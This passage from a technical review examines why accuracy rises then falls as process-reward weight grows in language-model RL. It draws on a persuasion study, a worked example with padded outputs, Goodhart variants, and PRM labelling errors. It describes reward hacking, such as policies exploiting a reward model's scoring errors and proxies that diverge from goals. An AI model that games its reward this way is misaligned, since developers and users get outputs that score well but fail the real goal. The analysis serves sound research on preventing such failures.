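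The missing signal probably explains only part of the gain. If 21% of groups gave no signal, the outcome-only run had learned from about 63 steps' worth of informative groups by step 80. The run at w = 0.5 had learned from about 59 steps' worth by step 60, yet it scored 52.5% against the outcome-only run's 35.8%. This count is rough because some groups are more informative than others, but it suggests that the belief reward also helped by showing which turns mattered.

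Liu and colleagues also cite as evidence a correlation of 0.786 between the belief reward's share of the advantage and the acceptance rate during training. This correlation is harder to interpret, because a policy's outcomes become more alike as it improves, which by itself raises the belief reward's share.

### Why the higher weight closed fewer deals

The belief reward separates success from failure but hardly distinguishes full acceptance from conditional acceptance. At w = 0.5, the weighted belief rewards in a conversation sum to at most 0.5. Their sum averaged 0.479 for full acceptance, 0.461 for conditional acceptance, 0.173 for no decision and 0.150 for rejection. A person who accepts conditionally has already changed their mind almost completely, so moving to full acceptance adds only 0.018 to the weighted belief reward, compared with 2 to the outcome reward.

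Liu and colleagues also express this as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen full acceptance has a higher belief reward than a randomly chosen conditional one. It was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC for full acceptances against all other endings combined was much higher, at 0.881 across six different persuaders. A developer who checked only that figure would probably have trusted the score. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, also measures how often attempts with high progress scores end in failure, which is a better check for this kind of fault.

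At w = 1, the policy changed beliefs as much as before, but fewer of those changes led to agreement. The best checkpoints at w = 1 and w = 0.5 had the same mean final belief, +0.67, but the one at w = 1 reached full acceptance in only 30.0% of conversations, compared with 52.5% at w = 0.5.

A reward that gives two endings the same score doesn't necessarily make the better one rarer, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a reason why the policy moved away from closing. They labelled 5,108 of the persuader's turns with thirteen kinds of conversational move. They compared turns within the same conversation to estimate how each move related to the belief reward, and conversations within the same scenario to estimate how it related to full acceptance. The rankings of the moves on these two measures had a correlation of 0.001.

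Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of full acceptance, the largest difference of any move, but it received the lowest belief reward. Open questions about the person's concerns received the highest belief reward but had no significant link to acceptance. Because turns are limited, a policy that asks more questions has fewer left to lay out the plan that gets a commitment.

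These are associations, and with only thirteen moves, the true correlation between the rankings could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.55 to +0.55. The pattern also has exceptions. In one conversation that the paper traces turn by turn, a concrete 30-day plan earned 72% of the total belief reward.

The advantage formula puts closing turns at a further disadvantage, as the same conversation shows. PROBE-RPO credits each turn with the belief rewards from that turn to the end, minus the group's average turn reward for each of those turns. The five turns received rewards of 0.00, 0.01, 0.72, 0.24 and 0.03, and the last one brought full acceptance. If the group average was also 0.2 per turn, the third turn gets about +0.39w and the closing turn −0.17w, because belief was already near its maximum and could rise very little. The outcome reward will usually outweigh this penalty, but by a smaller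 margin as w rises.

Normalisation also made the belief reward about three times as influential as it would have been from its raw size alone. PROBE-RPO divides the outcome reward by its standard deviation but only subtracts the mean from the belief reward. Within a group, the belief reward's spread was 4.9% of the outcome reward's at w = 0.5 and 8.6% at w = 1, but it supplied 15.6% and 27.1% of the total size of the advantages. The 27.1% share was apparently enough to do harm. For comparison, the best weight in the retrieval sweep by Wang and colleagues, 0.3 on separately normalised rewards, gives the step signal a share of roughly 23%.

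### Choosing the weight by training results

A developer who chose w by the acceptance rate on the training conversations would have picked the wrong run. That rate peaked at 58.3% for w = 1 and 52.1% for w = 0.5, but on the held-out scenarios the best checkpoint from the w = 1 run did worse than the best checkpoint from either of the other two runs. Between steps 60 and 80 of the w = 1 run, the training acceptance rate rose while the held-out rate fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

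Monitoring the step reward is no safer. In *RSPO* (2026), an online shopping agent trained only on a dense progress reward succeeded more often at first, then less often, while its average reward kept rising. Developers can avoid this mistake by measuring performance on the true goal with held-out tasks throughout training. *BuggyMLE* (2026) does this for machine learning engineering agents, and in one run its chosen checkpoint comes from before a late collapse.

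The persuasion study also found a warning sign that can be detected without held-out data. The outcome reward has two parts, the result of the conversation and the judge's marks for how the policy conducted it. During training, these parts were positively correlated at w = 0 and w = 0.5 (about 0.52 and 0.53) but negatively correlated at w = 1 (−0.29).

Acceptance in training was high at w = 1. If the only problem were a belief reward that neglects closing, acceptance should have suffered there too, so something about the learned behaviour must also have failed to carry over to the test scenarios. Of those scenarios, 95% had high stakes, against 48% in training, and test conversations could last ten turns instead of six. Testing the w = 1 policy on new scenarios of the training kind, with the same six-turn limit, would show how much of the drop comes from the change of setting.

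### Whether noise was to blame

Random error is unlikely to have caused the drop here. Wang and colleagues blame noise for the drop in their own sweep, which could mean random error. But here the software calculates the belief score directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling an answer, so scoring the same text again gives nearly the same number. When Liu and colleagues rescored 25 training conversations by a slightly different method, the correlations with the original scores were between 0.984 and 0.989 for the three questions. Averaging repeated measurements would therefore have changed very little.

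The policy did not need to trick the scorer either. The simulated person's answers did become more favourable, as the reward was designed to encourage. But being receptive to a proposal is different from agreeing to it, and even a perfect measure of receptiveness would not measure agreement. An inverted-U curve can therefore arise even with a bounded, low-variance score if the score measures something other than the goal.

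This does not settle what happened in the retrieval sweep. The step scores there come from a trained PRM, which can misjudge individual steps, whereas PROBE-RPO queries the same frozen model that decides whether to accept. That PRM also learned from GPT-4o's preference for the more logical step, which is not the same as reaching the right answer. Comparing the PRM's scores for right answers and near misses, at both low and high weights, would help show which problem mattered more.

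The persuasion study tested only three weights, so the best one could be well above or below 0.5. Liu and colleagues also trained only one run per setting, so an unlucky run could account for part of the decline at w = 1. Bad luck alone is less likely because the process-only policy, trained in a separate run, also ended with many conditional acceptances and few full ones.

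## Why accuracy can rise and then fall as the weight grows

In the persuasion study, precisely measuring the wrong quantity was enough to produce a rise and then a fall. A short calculation gives the general condition for this pattern, assuming a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The condition applies to any process score, with or without errors.

### The slope of the curve

Let O be the outcome reward of a complete output, P its process score (however the developer combines the step scores) and τ the strength of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

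average of (O + w × P) − τ × KL divergence from the starting policy

If training continues until it can gain nothing more, each output to a given question ends up with the probability

starting probability × exp((O + wP) ÷ τ) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to chatbots that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses it to explain why true reward declines late in training on a learned reward.

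A small increase in w changes each output's probability at a relative rate of (P − average P) ÷ τ. Outputs that score above the policy's current average become more common, and the rest become rarer. Multiplying these changes by O and adding them up gives the effect on accuracy:

slope of accuracy in w = covariance of O and P under the current policy ÷ τ

Covariance is positive when outputs with higher process scores also tend to be right. If O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the covariance equals

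a × (1 − a) × (average P of right outputs − average P of wrong outputs)

where a is the accuracy. Accuracy therefore rises with w as long as right outputs score better on average than wrong ones, and it turns where the two averages meet. Since raising w changes which outputs the policy writes, it also changes both averages. The average process score, by contrast, never falls as w grows, because its slope is the variance of P divided by τ.

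A PRM's scores must covary with correctness among solutions to the same question to be useful for training. A PRM might give high scores to every solution of an easy question and low scores to every solution of a hard one. Its scores would then correlate well with correctness over a whole benchmark, but the policy could learn nothing from them, because it cannot choose the question.

Shapira and colleagues also prove an exact formula for large changes. Applied here, the total change in accuracy since w = 0 is the covariance of O with exp(wP ÷ τ), divided by the average of exp(wP ÷ τ), both under the policy at w = 0. At a high w, the exponential gives nearly all the influence to the few highest-scoring outputs. If a few rare wrong outputs are among them, they can make the covariance negative, which puts accuracy below its level at w = 0, even if right outputs score much better on average.

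### A worked example

In an example with τ = 1, the starting policy writes three types of output for one question. One type is padded and might restate the question, add several lines of safe algebra and never reach the answer.

| Type of output | Starting probability | Outcome reward O | Process score P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.30 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary wrong output | 0.69 | 0 | 0.2 |
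| Padded wrong output | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 |

At w = 10, the three types have weights of 0.30 × e⁹ ≈ 2,431, 0.69 × e² ≈ 5 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220. Accuracy is the first type's share of the total, 2,431 ÷ 2,656, or 0.92. The same calculation at other values of w gives the full curve.

| w | Accuracy | Share of padded outputs | Average process score | Accuracy if padded outputs score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
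| 0 | 0.54 | 0.007 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.014 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.031 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.083 | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |

Accuracy peaks at 0.94 near w = 6.7, where e^(0.8w) = 207. By then ordinary mistakes have almost disappeared, and three quarters of the remaining wrong outputs are padded. The wrong outputs have an average reward of 0.8, the same as the sound solutions, so the covariance between reward and correctness is zero. Beyond w = 26, accuracy falls below the untrained policy's 0.30. Accuracy also fell below that of the untrained policy on three benchmarks in Jiang and Ferraro's sweep.

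The last column shows that padded outputs cause the whole decline. If the PRM scores them 0.2, like other wrong outputs, accuracy keeps rising as the weight grows. If it scores them 0.9, accuracy still falls eventually, but the peak moves to w = 8.6 and reaches 0.97. At 0.8 or below, no wrong output outscores a sound solution, and accuracy no longer falls.

Making the padded type rarer at the start helps surprisingly little. If it makes up one in ten thousand outputs instead of one in a hundred, the peak only moves from w = 6.7 to w = 12.4. As w grows without limit, the policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest process score, however rare they were at the start.

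### Weight, penalty strength and training length

Weakening the penalty by lowering τ increases the influence of the process score, as raising w does, but it also increases the influence of the outcome reward, so the two settings are only partial substitutes. In the example, a sound solution earns 1 + 0.8w and a padded output earns w, so the padded output earns more once w exceeds 5. Lowering τ therefore brings accuracy closer to 1 when w is below 5, but lowering it far enough brings accuracy down to 0 when w is above 5.

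When there is no penalty, training longer has much the same effect as lowering τ. Suppose each update multiplies an output's probability by exp(η(O + wP)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After n updates, the policy is exactly the one that a finished run with a penalty of τ = 1 ÷ (ηn) would produce, so doubling the number of updates has the same effect as halving τ.

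| w | Accuracy after training equivalent to τ = 1 | After twice as long | After five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

A developer who compared these weights after the shorter training would choose 10, but a longer run at that weight would fail. Even 6.7, the best weight in the original calculation, is above the threshold of 5. The persuasion run at w = 1 also got worse as training continued.

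The covariance result also holds for real updates, which do not exactly match this idealised one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a fixed trait of outputs, such as being right, the change in its average over one update equals its covariance with the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. The paper checks this in a small simulation by adding up the covariances and comparing the sum with the observed trait level. The result does not require a KL penalty, so it also applies to runs such as those in *ProRAG*.

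Sampling can delay the fall in accuracy, because training cannot reinforce an output that the policy never produces. If 1% of outputs are padded, only about 8% of groups of eight contain one. Two runs with identical settings may therefore start to decline at different times, depending on when the policy first produces enough padded outputs.

The calculation explains the fall better than it explains the rise. In the shared form, raising w also takes weight away from the outcome reward, and the slope becomes

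a × (1 − a) × (average P of right outputs − average P of wrong outputs − 1) ÷ τ

With process scores between 0 and 1, this can never be positive, yet Zou and colleagues found rising accuracy in a shared sweep. Rescaling the rewards may explain some of the rise. A more basic reason is that the formula describes where training ends, while developers use process rewards largely to get there sooner. Training on an exact outcome reward with a weak enough penalty would also reach high accuracy eventually, but many groups of sampled answers would provide no signal along the way.

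### What "noise" can mean

Random error differs each time the same text is scored. It occurs when a judge model samples its verdicts, or when a developer recomputes a score from fresh attempts to finish the solution. If the true success rate is one half, a score computed from eight attempts has a standard deviation of 0.18.

Random error in the process reward has zero covariance with correctness, so it adds variance to the updates without changing their average. Suppose the two rewards are uncorrelated, each has unit spread, and half the variance of the process reward is random error. Training then needs roughly 4% more outputs at w = 0.3, and 29% more at w = 0.9, to match the precision of error-free scores. In a run of fixed length, this could make the higher weight somewhat worse. But over n updates the useful signal grows in proportion to n, while the accumulated error grows only in proportion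 to the square root of n, so longer training or larger groups would recover the loss.

A trained PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are mostly systematic, and averaging repeated scores of the same output would not remove them. Random mistakes in its training labels can become systematic errors. For example, if a labeller approves several steps that merely restate the question, the PRM may learn to score such steps highly and will then do so throughout the policy's training.

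Even systematic error does not make accuracy fall as the weight grows if the error is unrelated to correctness. Suppose P = c × O + X, where c is positive and the error X is independent of O among the starting policy's outputs. The exponential then splits into one factor for O and another for X, so the two remain independent at every weight. Their covariance therefore stays at zero, and accuracy never falls. Systematic error can cause a decline only if it raises the scores of wrong outputs in particular, as it does for the padded type.

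A score can also be free of error and still measure the wrong thing, as the persuasion study showed. In the worked example, the PRM might be wrong about the padded steps, or those steps might all be valid and scored correctly. The curve would be the same in either case, because the formula uses only the numbers.

"Overfitting to noise" only loosely describes what the policy does. In statistics, overfitting means learning accidents of one sample that do not recur in the next. The PRM can do this when it learns from its labels, but the policy writes new outputs in every round and meets the same scoring errors again, so it is learning a real pattern in the PRM's scoring. The phrase fits if "noise" means the PRM's systematic errors, but not if it means random error, which gives the policy nothing stable to learn, or a score that correctly measures the wrong thing.

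A developer can tell these apart by checking outputs from late in training. Scoring the same text again reveals random error. If the scores are stable but careful human graders reject steps that the PRM approves, the error is systematic. If the graders agree with the PRM and the answers are still wrong, the score measures something other than the goal.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

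In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus independent error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. If goal and error are normally distributed with equal variance, an output that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better, so the score exaggerates a real improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. When the error is equally large everywhere, that correction shrinks all scores by the same factor, which has the same effect as lowering w.

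Independent error is harmful when extreme errors are common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where the true value has no upper limit. If the error is independent and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), the true value grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while staying close to the starting policy and performing no better than it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the two are negatively correlated among the top scores.

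Heavy tails are an unlikely cause of the falls in accuracy discussed here. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal scores when they sampled text for two open reward models, and they note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A step score between 0 and 1 is bounded, but a sum of step scores is bounded only if the number of steps is. They also acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the true value, and this dependence makes the worked example fail without any extreme scores.

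The example is closer to the extremal variant, in which optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Padded outputs are so rare at first that they barely affect that relationship. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a reason to expect this of learned rewards. A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses matches the true reward early in the policy's training, but its data contain few of the responses the policy writes later. The change can also be abrupt. In the example, accuracy drops by one point between w = 5 and w = 10, then by 32 points between w = 10 and w = 20.

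In causal Goodhart, a proxy is correlated with the goal, but the policy can raise the proxy without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured over-optimisation of learned rewards, suggests answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative. The open questions in the persuasion study may be a similar case.

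The adversarial variant involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include in it the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A policy can also exploit a process reward, but it needs no plan to do so. In the example, padded outputs become dominant simply because updates reinforce whatever scores well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure adversarial behaviour because its models were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

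### Proxies that correlate only at the start

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the idea behind extremal Goodhart. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed has its cars block the motorway entrances, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast and leaves everyone else waiting.

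In the worked example, the process score P is hackable even though its correlation with correctness under the starting policy is 0.96. The combined reward, O + wP, where O is the outcome reward, has a correlation of 0.98 at w = 4 and 0.97 at w = 10. Maximising it without a penalty gives an accuracy of 1 at w = 4 and 0 at w = 10. A developer who measured only the correlation before training could hardly tell these weights apart.

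Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² term is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It equals the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. In the example, the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.81 at w = 10, 0.59 at w = 20 and 0.17 at w = 30. The actual values are 0.92, 0.60 and 0.17, so the bound is nearly exact once padded outputs are common.

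The theorem also suggests penalising χ² instead of KL. Between the peak at w = 6.7 and w = 30, the KL divergence in the example rises from 1.1 to 3.6, while χ² rises from 2.1 to 68. A χ² penalty therefore discourages large increases in rare outputs much more strongly. But in a language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the two penalties performed almost equally well. The true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty.

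According to the theorem, the required penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), so raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly halves it. A more accurate PRM should therefore tolerate a larger process weight. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reach a related conclusion for rewards learned from comparisons between whole responses. In their model, the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 2.3 to the safe KL divergence but raises the upper limit on the gain by only about a tenth.

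This prediction depends on which errors the improvement removes. If the PRM in the example scored ordinary wrong outputs at 0 instead of 0.2, its correlation with correctness would rise slightly, and peak accuracy would go from 0.94 to 0.95. But the best weight would fall from 6.7 to 5.6, because ordinary mistakes would disappear sooner and leave the padded outputs as the main problem. The tolerable weight rises when fewer wrong outputs get top scores, which a higher average accuracy does not ensure.

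### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

There is a class of step rewards for which the weight cannot change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They begin with a potential, Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number. In a written solution, the state is the question plus the text so far. The added reward for a step is

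γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before the step)

where γ discounts later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. They proved that adding this reward preserves the best policy and that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added step reward is guaranteed to do so.

When γ = 1, the core of the proof is that each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is zero for every finished output, all outputs to a question receive the same total, −Φ(start). Adding w times this constant to every output's reward cannot change which output is best. The constant also has no covariance with O, so the slope derived earlier is zero at every weight.

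In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the need for this form with an experiment from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. When the reward comes from a potential, the cyclist loses exactly as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back, so riding in a circle adds no reward overall.

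Raw PRM scores don't cancel in this way, so summing them can favour long solutions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about repeated step bonuses in general, and adds that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour is best.

Rewarding the change in the PRM's score comes closer to the required form. Suppose the scores after the first three steps of a four-step solution are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, and the developer sets the potential to zero at the question and at the end. The step rewards are then +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.7, which sum to zero. At w = 1, the last step's total reward is +0.3 if the answer is correct and −0.7 if it is wrong. The total for a correct answer is larger when the PRM's score before the last step is lower.

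The most useful potential is the true chance of success from each state, which PRMs trained on the share of successful completions are trained to estimate. An inaccurate potential may slow learning, but it does not change the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length, this holds for any potential that is zero in all final states.

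Several methods use score differences but leave out that last condition. Liu and colleagues note that their belief rewards can change the best policy, because final belief varies between conversations. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score of the reasoning as the potential, so the differences add up to the score of the finished response. That score also varies between responses, so any protection against changing the best policy has to come from elsewhere, for example keeping the bonus small enough that a wrong answer can't outscore a right one.

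The effect of shaping rewards also depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. If each token receives the sum of all later step rewards, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the shaping rewards from a given step onwards add up to minus the potential before that step. This sum does not depend on what the policy writes in the step, so it cannot favour one continuation over another. If each token receives only the reward of its own step, as in *ProRAG*, the potentials do not cancel, and a wrong potential can mislead the policy. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, gives its process reward the potential form but claims no full guarantee, partly because it applies the reward to whole outputs under GRPO's normalisation.

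The theorem also assumes that the potential is fixed and that the outcome reward is kept. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a potential that changes during training needs a modified formula, and that the guarantee does not cover a learned reward that replaces the original one. A developer who retrains the PRM during the run, or sets w = 1 in the shared form, therefore cannot rely on the original result.

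Performance can still fall at high weights when the process rewards of each output sum to zero, if each step or turn receives only its own share. Zhu and colleagues used rewards of this kind in their dialogue sweep, and performance dropped at the highest weight.

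## How step-level reward models go wrong, and how often

Whether a high process weight lowers accuracy depends largely on which wrong steps and wrong answers the PRM scores highly. Many of these scoring errors start in the step labels. Researchers can measure the errors without training a policy by comparing the labels, or a trained PRM's scores, with human graders' judgements.

### Labels from sampled continuations

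Developers use one of two rules to label a step from sampled continuations. Under the soft rule, the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Under the hard rule, the step is labeled correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

Suppose a solution to an easy question contains the line 7 × 8 = 54. A model continues the solution eight times, and three of the continuations correct the error and reach the right answer. The false line receives 0.375 under the soft rule and counts as correct under the hard rule. Now suppose a solution to an olympiad problem contains a valid substitution, but all eight continuations make a later mistake and reach a wrong answer. The valid step receives 0 under both rules, so it ranks below the false line.

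Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% with eight samples and 99.9% with 64. The chances are the same for a valid step on a question so hard that the model succeeds from there only 10% of the time. Under the soft rule, extra samples remove the random error, but the labels for both steps settle at 0.1.

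*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human labels on the PRM800K test set. They agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models generated the samples. Agreement was slightly lower with a general model of 32 billion parameters (63.1%) than with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion (66.5%).

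The kind of labeling mistake depends on the model that writes the continuations. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four models label solutions in which humans had marked the first wrong step. On questions that a model seldom solved, it tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even when continuing from correct steps. The stronger Qwen model placed the error too late mainly on questions it usually solved, because it fixed the mistake and reached the right answer. The step with the actual error then carries the label "correct". These labeling mistakes recur for the same kind of step, so a PRM can learn them.

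Xie and colleagues give examples of scoring errors by a PRM trained on sampled labels. It scored the claim that 481 is prime at 88.9 out of 100, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another solution, it scored a correct conversion from base 3 at only 40.3.

Positive labels are especially unreliable for steps that barely pass the hard rule. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 3.17 million steps, each with 16 continuations, from solutions to visual questions. They compared two subsets of equal size with similar shares of steps labelled wrong (12.6% and 11.0%). The subset with the higher average success rate, 0.72 against 0.60, produced the better PRM. By choosing solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and had reliable positive labels, they matched the performance of training on the full data set with only 10% of the data.

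They also modelled the labels as flipping at random at a fixed rate. In that model, once a quarter of the labels are wrong, the typical size of an update no longer depends on how informative the step is. Xie and colleagues measured a higher error rate, but on different data, and real label errors don't occur at random.

### Cleaning the labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team first tried requiring more than one successful continuation before labeling a step correct. Results got worse as the threshold rose, presumably because a stricter rule also rejects valid steps on hard questions. The team had more success keeping a solution only if the sampled labels and a judge model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them clearly beat one trained on all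 the sampled labels.

Xie and colleagues address the two kinds of error separately. A judge model first checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with human labels to at most 71.0%. They then train a PRM, replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set margin, and retrain after each of three rounds. The second stage can undo isolated label errors, but it can hardly correct a mistake that the PRM has already learned with confidence.

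Ding and colleagues use no outside judge. They favour questions that the labelling model usually solves, and use soft labels just before the estimated first error, where the hard rule is least precise. They also divide a soft label by the model's success rate on the whole question. If three of eight continuations succeed on a question the model solves half the time, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75.

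Both methods greatly improved scores on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 mathematics solutions with human error labels. The F1 score, explained below, rose from 30.4 to 57.4 for Xie and colleagues and from 19.9 to 59.1 for Ding and colleagues. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5, so training on cleaned sampled labels worked about as well as training on human ones. The improvement was uneven, however. On the benchmark's OlympiadBench problems, the PRM of Xie and colleagues found the first error in 35.8% of faulty solutions, up from 12.6%, but it still accepted only about 60% of the correct ones.

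### Accuracy on step-level benchmarks

On ProcessBench, a model must identify the first wrong step or judge the whole solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). A model that approves every solution therefore scores 0.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a step-level reward model that reads the later steps of a solution before judging an earlier one. In their test without the later steps, the model misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. Adding those steps cut this to 15.7%, largely because the model stopped penalising detours that the solution later used. GRPO scores finished outputs, so the later steps would be available and a reward model of this kind could be used in training too.

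The table gives results from the Qwen team, Xie and colleagues (the NAIT model), and Zhang and colleagues. The two middle columns cover Omni-MATH, the hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets.

| Scorer | Source of step labels | First error found in faulty solutions, % | Correct solutions accepted, % | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM | sampled continuations | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
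| 7B PRM | judge model | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| 7B PRM | humans (PRM800K) | 29.8 | 86.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-NAIT | sampled, then cleaned | 32.9 | 61.9 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | sampled and judge in agreement | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | sampled and judge in agreement | 64.8 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | stronger model's analyses, then PRM800K | 72.5 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
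| o1-mini as judge | none | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

The Qwen team's 72B model from January 2025 still has the highest F1 of the trained PRMs here, although GPRM-14B is much smaller and finds more of the errors on Omni-MATH. Both score below o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Frontier models from 2026 would presumably do even better as judges.

Some published scores also slightly overstate how well PRMs perform. For PRMs that output a number, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) picks the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" that gives the best F1 on the MATH problems, which are part of the benchmark. A policy in training receives the raw score, without a cut-off to correct it.

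PRMs do worst on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, which is where a process reward has the most to add. The Qwen team tested PRMs on 521 such solutions. Averaged over the four problem sets, its own two models caught the error in 53.9% and 58.1% of cases, and none of the others it tested exceeded 38.2%.

Many PRMs mostly score the final answer. Developers often rate a whole solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all its step scores, so the lowest score matters most. In four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. This is partly expected for a PRM trained on success rates, since a wrong answer becomes certain only once the solution states it. But in training, such a score largely repeats the outcome reward and does little to help find the faulty step.

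The longer a correct solution is, the more chances a step-level reward model has to reject a sound step. GPRM-14B accepts 78.3% of correct Omni-MATH solutions. If those solutions averaged ten steps and the model's errors were independent, it would reject about 2.4% of sound steps. At that rate, it would accept about 61% (0.783²) of correct solutions with twenty steps.

Outside mathematics, PRMs can be much less accurate. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains one to judge reasoning about faulty program code, and it was right on 77.1% of human-verified steps. At that rate, it would misjudge between four and five steps on average in a twenty-step solution, and would judge every step correctly in about one in 180 such solutions.

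The PRM's precision is 80.8% and its recall is 78.6%. If a positive is a sound step, these figures imply that it approves about a quarter of unsound steps. In a fully sound twenty-step solution, it would approve 78.6% of the steps on average, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Making one step unsound would lower that average by less than three points, so a single bad step is very hard to detect from the solution's average score. Crediting each step with its own score, as *ProRAG* does, avoids this problem, but training may then directly reinforce the unsound steps that the PRM approves.

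### Scoring a policy that keeps changing

Benchmarks test a PRM on a fixed set of solutions, but during training the policy changes with every update, and the updates favour steps that the PRM scores highly. Suppose the PRM approves 25% of unsound steps at first, and training then halves the number of unsound steps it rejects without reducing the number it approves. The PRM now approves 40% of the remaining unsound steps, even though it has not changed. Its benchmark accuracy is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on its accuracy late in training.

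PRMs trained on success rates have a further problem, because the model that wrote the continuations for the labels is usually not the policy in training. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

score − new policy's success rate = (score − labelling policy's success rate) + (labelling policy's success rate − new policy's success rate)

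If the labelling policy succeeds from a step 80% of the time and the new policy 50%, even a PRM that learned its labels perfectly will score that step 0.3 too high for the new policy. Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on an eight-billion-parameter model and compared its scores with the success rates of a weaker two-billion-parameter model. The scores were too high on average, and more so on a data set the PRM was not trained on. If the policy improves during training, this part of the error could shrink or the scores could become too low, but the policy's text may still become less like the PRM's training data.

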